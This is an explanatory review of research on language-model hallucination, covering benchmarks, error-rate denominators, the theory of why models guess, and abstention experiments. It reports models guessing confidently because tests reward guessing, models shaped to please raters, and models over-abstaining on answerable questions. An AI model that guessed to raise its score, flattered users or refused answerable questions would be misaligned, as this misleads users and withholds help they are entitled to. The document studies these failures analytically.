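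A published test can also lose its value if developers train models on the questions. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of its questions, and when it released version 1.1 of its test, it compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private ones. On average, the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If many of the models had learned the published answers, the average should have been higher on those questions.

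### Long answers with citations

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to resemble longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

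Outside programming, an automated judge breaks each reply into single claims, searches for evidence and opens the cited works, including PDFs. It checks two things about each claim:

- Reference: does the cited work exist, and are its details correct?
- Content: does the work support the claim?

A claim that fails either check is a hallucination, and the rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrongly described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's questions had to have answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

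To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each of these three fields and checked up to five claims per reply, which gives at most 1,500 claims per field.

In programming, the judge looks for packages that do not exist, imports of things a package does not contain, and calls to invented functions or arguments. A reply with even one such mistake counts as a hallucination, so the percentages in the "programming" column below are shares of replies. The average combines them with shares of claims.

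| Model | Average | Programming | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% |

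Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the best system in the test. It greatly helped both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with research and medical guidelines. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming, but those differences are small enough to be chance.

The judge counted a hallucination if a model cited the wrong guideline for a true statement about cancer drugs. The rates for these 2025 models can therefore include true medical statements, and the 60% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 without search does not mean that 60% of what it wrote was false.

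### Real papers with invented contents

Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. A claim that fails both checks is counted in both columns. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming that all the rates refer to the same claims.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Unsupported content among claims with a correct reference |
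|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models' answers, but it did less to improve the accuracy of their claims about the works they cited. Even when GPT-5.2 cited a real paper correctly, about half the time the paper did not support the claim.

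The researchers suggest that one reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopaedic sources. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from citing pages it could read.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students independently labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers. They agreed on 92.5% of the content verdicts, and the judge matched their consensus on 87.9%. The judge's errors could easily produce a gap of two or three points between models, but they can hardly explain the fall from 84% to 30% in Claude's research answers.

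### What changes the rate for the same model

The hallucination rate usually rose as a conversation went on, except in programming. A test with single questions would not have shown this. Models could see their earlier replies, and they later repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn. Programming conversations tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function, which left fewer chances to invent something.

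Reasoning before answering reduced hallucination in some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its non-reasoning model. More reasoning also produced longer answers with more claims and references, so a model could lower its rate per claim without making fewer errors per answer.

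In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions about real but obscure artworks and papers, such as little-known works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about invented ones. The models guessed more often, and abstained less often, when the artwork or paper was real. A test that uses only questions about non-existent things, as one part of the test by Bang and colleagues does, may therefore make models look more careful than they are. The models also abstained far more often on the short questions than in the long conversations, which is another reason not to apply a rate from one format to the other.

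### When the test supplies the truth

Models can also get things wrong when the answer is in front of them. *HalluWorld* (2026) uses the idea of a reference world, as Liu and colleagues do in their definition, and builds artificial worlds whose contents the testers know completely, so they need not search the web for evidence.

One part of the test uses grid worlds written out as text. On its 12 hardest combinations of level and text format, the seven best models had average hallucination rates between 15.5% and 20.0%. o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had the lowest rate at 15.5%. The newer GPT-5.5 averaged 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 17.8%, both in reasoning mode. Rates could differ widely between combinations, even for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, for example, ranged from 0% on two combinations to 56.1% on another.

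A combination counted as hard only if at least five models hallucinated on it at least 20% of the time. Because the researchers selected these combinations for their high failure rates, the averages are weak evidence of how often models fail on the rest.

Professional documents are a more realistic case. Artificial Analysis also runs a version of a legal test from the company Harvey, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice. A panel of three judges compares each piece of work with the documents supplied for the task. If it contains a material hallucination, it gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This standard is much stricter than a rate per claim. If a model hallucinated in only 0.5% of its claims, independently of one another, 63% of documents with 200 claims would still contain at least one hallucination:

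1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A lawyer who has to sign the document may reasonably care more about the 63% than about the 0.5%.

### Easy questions, again and again

At the other extreme, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a set of 544 prompts, with text and images, that almost anyone can answer. The prompts cover 20 basic abilities. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The set is meant to test whether a model can solve a task, and slight variations of it, every time.

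*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top 12 models scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct answer across repeated attempts was enough. When models had to be right every time, the best one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4% of the question families, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking covers about 18 models, and the scores depend on how much reasoning each one does.

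The best model's 92.4% is the share of families of related questions it passed, and a model can fail a family by getting one prompt wrong. Rojas concludes that the model still gets roughly one easy question in 13 wrong, but its error rate on individual questions could be lower. Suppose a family has four prompts and a model gets each right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will pass 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of the families, although it gets only one answer in 50 wrong.

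The exam measures consistency, which only partly overlaps with avoiding hallucination. Kalai and colleagues would count a wrong colour as a hallucination because it is a plausible falsehood. Fan and colleagues would classify errors of reasoning, such as a failed calculation, separately. The exam also gives credit only for correct answers, so an honest "I can't read the sign" fails just as a wrong colour does.

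The scores may not stay comparable for long. Google has invited the public to submit, by 15 December 2026, everyday questions that models still get wrong. If it adds them to the exam, models will score lower without having become less reliable.

### Invented references in the newest models

Fabricated citations, a well-known kind of hallucination, have become much rarer. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They looked for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tried the original prompts on newer systems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely invented citations, but some other models still did.

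This was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that the two Stanford researchers retested. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to see how much of each original effect remained. They classified 22 findings as expired, 17 as weakened, eight as persisting and three as stronger than before.

The expired findings include invented citations and mistakes in counting letters, such as DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Queen and Zou call a finding expired when a fifth or less of the original effect remains on the fitted trend, so an expired problem can persist. If they measured the effect as the share of fake citations, a rate of up to 11% would qualify. Individual models can also still show an effect strongly after it has expired on the trend.

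Two related findings, on hallucinations in specialised fields and on invented software package names, have weakened but still apply. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report from *Nature*, the analysis it covers appeared in a blog post and has not been peer reviewed.

The result seems to conflict with HalluHard, where Claude Opus 4.5 got 38.6% of its references wrong without search. But the models in HalluHard are older, and the task is harder because half the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. HalluHard's judge also rejected references to real works if the details were wrong, whereas Walters and Wilder were looking for works that did not exist. A model that never invented papers could still do badly on HalluHard by misdescribing real ones.

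### Comparing the denominators

The table shows what each of the main figures is a share of.

| Source | What counts against the model | Divided by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | A wrong short answer | Questions without a fully correct answer | 4% for Gemini 4 Argon |
| Fan and colleagues, three fields | A claim with a bad reference or without support in the cited work | Checked claims | 29.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search, on research |
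| Fan and colleagues, programming | At least one invented package, import or function call | Replies | 15.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
| Rojas, on Humanity's First Exam | At least one failure in a family of questions | Families | 7.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Queen and Zou, on the 2023 study | A citation of a work that does not exist | Citations | 55% for GPT-3.5 |

The figures in the last column are measured differently, so readers can't use them to rank these systems. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is a share of only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to less than 4% of all questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 7.6% would probably be lower if the exam counted single prompts.

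For a company choosing a model, the best denominator for an error rate is usually the unit its staff will act on. A support desk that sends out single short answers needs to know what share of them will be wrong. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate has to be combined with accuracy to give that figure, as the results for Claude 4.5 Haiku showed. A hospital that files whole summaries needs to know how many contain an error that matters, and would have to measure this on its own documents.

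### Counts without a denominator

Fabricated references can become more common in published papers even as models produce a smaller share of them. According to UA.News, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, warns that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023. He thinks this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones. If the share of fake references fell from 55% to 1% while people used models to write 100 times as many references, the number of fakes would still nearly double.

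Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, classifies errors in a report for the Australian government as hallucinations, although the correction notice he quotes gives no cause for them. A version dated 26 September 2025 replaced the original of 4 July to correct errors in the citations, the reference list and the summary of a legal case. According to the notice, the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations.

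Trackers of court filings that cite invented cases also count incidents. They can include a filing only if someone, often a judge or the opposing lawyer, notices the problem and the tracker's maintainers hear about it. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have written with a model's help, so the count can't be converted into a rate. The count can rise because more lawyers use models or more judges check citations, even if each new model invents fewer cases than the last.

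## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model asked for a court case will often invent one instead of saying that it knows of no suitable case. Kalai and colleagues prove mathematically that a model fitted to text in pretraining will make errors of this kind, even if every sentence in the text is true. They argue that the errors survive later training because developers compare models on tests that give more credit for guessing than for abstaining.

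### Judging a statement and writing one

A simple program can avoid ever stating a falsehood by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting random documents from an accurate collection. Pretraining, however, fits a model to the whole distribution of text from which those documents came, so the model should also produce plausible sentences that were not in the collection.

To show how this leads to errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Suppose all plausible texts fall into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. A classifier labels each text it is given as valid or erroneous. Half of the texts are valid and come from the same distribution as the training data. The other half are picked at random from E.

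Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it gives every text a probability. A text counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error if it is not. Let err_iiv be the share of texts that the model mislabels in this way, and err the probability that the model produces an error when it writes. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

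The misclassification rate is doubled because only half of the texts being classified are valid. A model that classifies no valid text correctly may mislabel only about 50% of the texts, but nearly everything it writes may be wrong.

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is very small for a birthday in a fixed format, since only one date is right and 364 are wrong. For a yes-or-no question it is at least 1, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple choice.

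The second correction, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it labels valid and their combined frequency in real text. Kalai and colleagues compare this to checking whether a weather forecaster's average predicted chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rained.

An invented case shows how the terms fit together. Suppose real text always gives a certain person's correct birthday, but the model never saw it and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It is right about the wrong dates and mislabels the correct one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is

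2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%,

and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelling separately. If the model labels an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's weight in the test. If it labels valid texts as errors, it has given each of them too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability must lie on other texts below the 1/|E| threshold. Valid texts can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest lies on errors.

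### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining adjusts a model to make the training text as probable as possible. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down slightly would improve the fit, and further training would tend to do this. Training would likewise tend to scale them up if the total were too low. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the training loss with respect to this scaling, so δ should be close to zero once training has settled.

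They call a model with a small δ calibrated. Calibration usually compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, whereas δ compares what the model writes with what real text contains, so a model can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. A model that always abstained on the birthday in the example would correctly indicate that it did not know the date, but its δ would be 1, because real text always gives a date. The bound would then allow an error rate of zero.

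OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 are consistent with this explanation. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the pretrained model assigned to its answers closely matched how often those answers were right. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning.

### Which errors to expect

The bound matters only where valid and invalid texts are hard to tell apart. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models learn to recognise misspellings and rarely produce them.

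Other errors arise because the model is poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them and gets at least half of the completions wrong, however much data it is trained on. Letter counting is a milder case, since models receive tokens instead of letters.

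Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a person's birthday from their name or from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues mention other causes of error, including falsehoods copied from the training text, problems too hard for any computer (such as breaking a cipher), and unusual prompts. For example, a model that has often met the usual riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead may get a variant wrong.

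### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the training data alone. They call a question a singleton if the data answers it exactly once. If the data contains N examples, the singleton rate is

sr = number of singletons / N.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The facts a model has seen can be used to predict its errors. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next item in a sample would be of a kind not yet seen. As Kalai and colleagues explain, his estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, of which 800 concern 40 famous people, with 20 statements each, and 200 concern people who appear only once. The next statement from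 the same sources then has roughly a 20% chance of concerning somebody new. A calibrated model gives dates about as often as its sources do, so it also gives dates for people who were not in its training data, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

The 20% is a share of statements. Of the 240 people in this collection, 200 (83%) are singletons, but questions about the 40 famous people come up far more often.

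The full theorem contains corrections that the rule of thumb leaves out. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is only about 0.5 percentage points. The next term depends on the amount of data. With a million examples it is 11.8 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only 7.7%, less δ. With 100 million examples it is 1.5 points, and the guarantee rises to 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get by with an error rate of about 20.1% in that case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

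Dates of birth and death fit the theorem well. Each has one correct value among hundreds, can be written only one way in a fixed format, and may appear only in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues give details from the minutes of town meetings as another example. Many figures in company reports are similar. A company's size gives some idea of how many people it employs, but a model can't infer from any pattern that the number is exactly 2,100. A growth rate is different when a model can calculate it from two revenue figures.

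The theorem doesn't cover country capitals, because texts mention them so often that their singleton rate is zero. It also doesn't explain invented references. A published paper usually appears on several web pages and in other papers' bibliographies, so few references should be singletons, yet models were notorious for inventing them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

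Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations, where they could control how many facts appeared only once (singletons). The hallucination rate started near 0% and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of singletons. They also deliberately miscalibrated a model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, which the δ in the bound allows. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites the same simulations to support an earlier form of the bound, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 and which did not include prompts or abstentions. Simulations are a fair test of the mathematics, but they can't show what share of a commercial chatbot's errors comes from singletons, because outsiders can't count the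 singletons in its training data.

### Why a right-or-wrong test favours guessing

After pretraining, developers are free to train a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

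while an abstention scores 0. Any chance of being right, however small, makes the guess the better choice. On 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, random guessing would earn about 3 points and produce 997 false dates. Abstaining every time would earn nothing.

The effect appears in two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues tested both models without telling them how errors would be scored.

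| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, though o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini ranked lower because it guessed less, not because it knew less. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty and told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

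Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common such scoring is. Nine, including tests of science, competition mathematics and software repair, graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

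These ten benchmarks are not a random sample, and how they score an admission of not knowing matters more for some than for others. IFEval checks instructions such as writing without commas, which doesn't depend on knowing a fact. The scoring matters more for SWE-bench, which tests software repair. A programmer would much rather hear that a model could not fix a fault than receive a broken repair, but both score 0.

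Automatic graders can add to the reward for guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, so a wrong guess can still earn credit.

One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

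### Stating the price of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose to keep the existing tests but change the scoring and tell the model about it. Each question would come with a confidence target t and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

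which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score simplifies to 4p − 3.

| Chance of being right | Expected score of answering | Score of abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | −2.99 | 0 | Abstain |
| 60% | −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |

The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula yields 3, the value used in the *Nature* version. With a penalty of 2, guessing would be worthwhile from about 67% confidence. The *Nature* version also describes an equivalent scheme with no penalty for errors, in which abstaining earns t points, here 75% of the credit for a right answer.

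Some exams for people have long deducted marks for wrong answers, with the penalty stated in the instructions. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine do this, as the American SAT once did. Some hallucination tests also penalize errors. The Artificial Analysis index, for example, subtracts one point per error, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty to appear in the prompt and the scheme to be used in the mainstream tests that developers already care about.

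Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because it determines whether the model should answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same model loses 0.6 points on average. When the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, no single policy suits both tests. OpenAI's guidelines for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which leaves open how sure a model should be before it answers.

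### A trial with four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether their scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They ran the test on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with the questions from SimpleQA.

The table shows results without and with the safeguard. The prompts used for the correct-answer and wrong-answer columns did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers follow from the scores in the paper.

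| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score when told that an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For three of the models, the safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would have rejected it. When scoring included a stated penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard improved every model's score.

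Kalai and colleagues report that it helped at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, though, they used a different procedure. The prompt told the models never to abstain, so each model chose the better of its two answers. That result shows that a second attempt helps a little, but it isn't evidence about abstention.

The trial also showed that the models judged their own reliability poorly. When the prompt said that an error would lose 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. All four models date from 2025, and some models from late 2026 guess far less when told to abstain if unsure.

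### How much scoring explains

The arithmetic showing that guessing can raise test scores is beyond dispute, but it is harder to establish whether this incentive explains how actual chatbots behave. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. Their evidence is that most prominent tests reward guessing and that developers use test scores to choose data, designs and training methods. It is reasonable to expect this to have an effect, but the paper does not show how large it is.

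Leaderboards encourage guessing, but differences between models suggest that developers have considerable freedom to resist that pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy. On the Artificial Analysis test, Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed when it lacked the answer, while Claude Fable 5.1 usually guessed, though their developers face the same leaderboards.

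Human feedback may be another cause. Raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences may learn to please them instead of being accurate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating how reliable a model seems, gives this post-training explanation alongside the one based on benchmark scoring. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies, because changing how benchmarks are scored would not change what raters prefer.

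The same paper cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This partly supports the incentive account. If a model has usable information about its uncertainty and still guesses, a lack of that information can't be the whole reason. However, the evidence covers only questions with a few fixed options, and the negative scores in the trial suggest that models use such information badly when they have to produce a name or date themselves.

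Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could therefore do well on the proposed tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. The prompt in the birthday test included "if you know" but did not specify how sure the model should be. The scheme also does not allow for a partial answer such as "some time in autumn", which may be the most useful honest reply. Search would not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

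### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and they reject the reading that the proof about pretraining shows hallucination will never go away. They describe a system that could never hallucinate because it would answer only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. In OpenAI's blog post, they also say that models can abstain when uncertain.

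Even for base models, the result holds only under certain conditions. It requires a small δ, which pretraining tends to produce but post-training may not preserve. It also assumes that every plausible text is either valid or an error, that users' prompts resemble those in the training data, and that the training data contains no falsehoods. The bound on singletons further assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another. Real training data does contain falsehoods, and real prompts differ from those in the training data, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual base models to make more errors than the bound implies. The proof already allows for abstentions in the training text, so adding more would not get around it.

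Other researchers claim that hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) extends an argument from the theory of computation that Cossio also restates. The argument uses a function whose output differs from each model's on at least one input, even if the model abstains on that input. But the function is defined only to differ from the models, and need not correspond to anything a user would ask.

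A further theorem states that each model fails on infinitely many inputs. The printed proof shows only one failure per model, because the model that the function contradicts on input number k is chosen by the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k. The proof is easy to repair by using an order in which every model appears infinitely often (0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2 and so on), so the theorem is true under its own definition of hallucination.

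Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer this correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could add a table of the right answers for those, and the model and table together would be such a method. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. The argument is sound for a model that may answer only yes or no. A model that may also decline to answer could run the program for a minute, say yes if it stopped, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. It would never give a false answer, but it would leave many questions open.

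Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can refuse to answer, but they write that refusing "reveals incompleteness" and treat incompleteness as a failure. Kalai and colleagues regard it as honest. Both groups accept that no model can answer every question correctly, and Mohsin and colleagues also list tests that reward confident guesses among the causes of hallucination. They disagree about whether a model that abstains when it cannot answer correctly still counts as hallucinating. If hallucination means presenting unsupported content as true, abstaining is not hallucination, and the theorems of Mohsin and colleagues do not show that hallucination is inevitable.

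A system with a database and a calculator is still a poor substitute for a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. In these settings, developers can therefore avoid false statements only by giving up some true statements that the model could otherwise have made.

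## What happens when a model is told not to make things up?

The simplest way to make a model abstain more often is to ask it to, by adding a sentence such as "If you are not sure, say that you don't know." This requires no further training, only the ability to edit the prompt. To measure the effect, researchers ask the same model the same questions with and without the instruction, then count how many unsupported answers and how many correct answers the instruction removes.

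The effect of telling a model not to make things up depends heavily on what the model has to judge. If someone gives it the leaflet about Aldermere, which doesn't mention beds, and asks how many beds the leaflet says the hospital has, the model only has to compare the question with the text in the prompt. A question about Kalai's birthday with no document attached is harder to decline, because the model has to judge its own recall.

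### When the source lacks the answer

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested an instruction to abstain on 50 questions, ten for each of five conditions of evidence:

- Answerable: the supplied text is enough to answer the question.
- Unanswerable: the text is empty or does not contain the answer.
- Conflicting: two sources contradict each other.
- Degraded retrieval: the text is on the right topic but lacks the answer.
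- Adversarial pressure: the question is unanswerable, but the prompt demands a confident answer.

A model should answer the first 10 questions and abstain on the other 40. The scoring counts only abstention as correct when there is a conflict, although many readers would prefer a reply that gave both versions.

The test covered three older OpenAI models, each in four set-ups: with no instruction, with a system prompt telling it to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, with a software check called a gate, and with both the prompt and the gate. The table shows hallucinations as a share of all 50 questions.

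| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Only 40 questions called for abstention, so the 38% for GPT-4o-mini means that it answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined. The instruction stopped this completely. Without it, GPT-4o-mini took one side in all ten conflicts and gave a confident answer to half of the prompts that demanded one.

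The downside was that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each declined to answer one of the ten answerable questions. GPT-3.5-turbo answered all ten but got one wrong.

The zeros also come from small samples. A model that hallucinated on 7% of such questions would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 40 of them without a failure. Hintsanen wrote the questions for the experiment, used only one wording of the instruction, and acknowledges that another might give different results.

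### What the gate added

The gate works outside the model and blocks a reply when it seems poorly supported. It combines three scores between 0 and 1:

- A is the level of agreement among three replies to the same question.
- P is the overlap in wording between the original reply and the reply to a rephrased question.
- C is the share of the reply's content words that occur in the supplied text.

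The support deficit is

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3,

and the gate replaces the reply with an abstention if S is above 0.55.

The gate works badly when sources conflict. A model may pick the same one of two contradictory answers every time, and the words of that answer will appear in the text. On its own, the gate let through seven of the ten conflicts for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. In the conflicts it missed, A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even those minimum values give a deficit of 0.54, just low enough to pass.

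Hintsanen concludes that getting close to zero hallucination required both the instruction and the gate. The results for the two stronger models weaken this claim. With the instruction alone, both responded correctly to 98% of the questions and never hallucinated. Adding the gate changed none of their figures, including over-abstention. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gate prevented one further error in 50 questions. The gate also requires many more calls to the model. Hintsanen reports about 22 per question, although the steps listed in the paper add up to seven.

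A second test gives stronger evidence for the gate. Hintsanen gave three models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with no accompanying text. None of the models abstained without an instruction. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. The gate alone raised GPT-3.5-turbo's abstention rate to 100%, so it can compensate when a model follows instructions poorly.

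However, this test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one that the model recalled from training. The gate is also strict when there is no text, because C is then zero and A and P have to add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. A chatbot with this gate would withhold many correct answers to general questions. The test measures how well each method stops the model from answering, which is useful mainly for a product that should never answer without a document.

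### The cost of abstaining in an older test

A larger experiment found much more over-abstention. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) used about 13,500 questions from three collections, including real Google searches. The original instruction asked the model to answer the question given some Wikipedia passages. A second version also told it to reply "I don't know" if the answer was not in the passages and could not be inferred from them.

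Under the second version, each model received either a passage unlikely to help or the passage that contained the answer. The table gives the lowest and highest abstention rates across the three collections.

| Model | Irrelevant passage | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 41–92% | 2–25% |
| Alpaca | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88–98% | 26–47% |
| Llama-2 | 79–98% | 52–62% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 usually abstained when they should have, but they also abstained on a large share of the questions whose answers were in the prompt. Llama-2 abstained on more than half of these questions. The instruction barely changed Alpaca's behavior.

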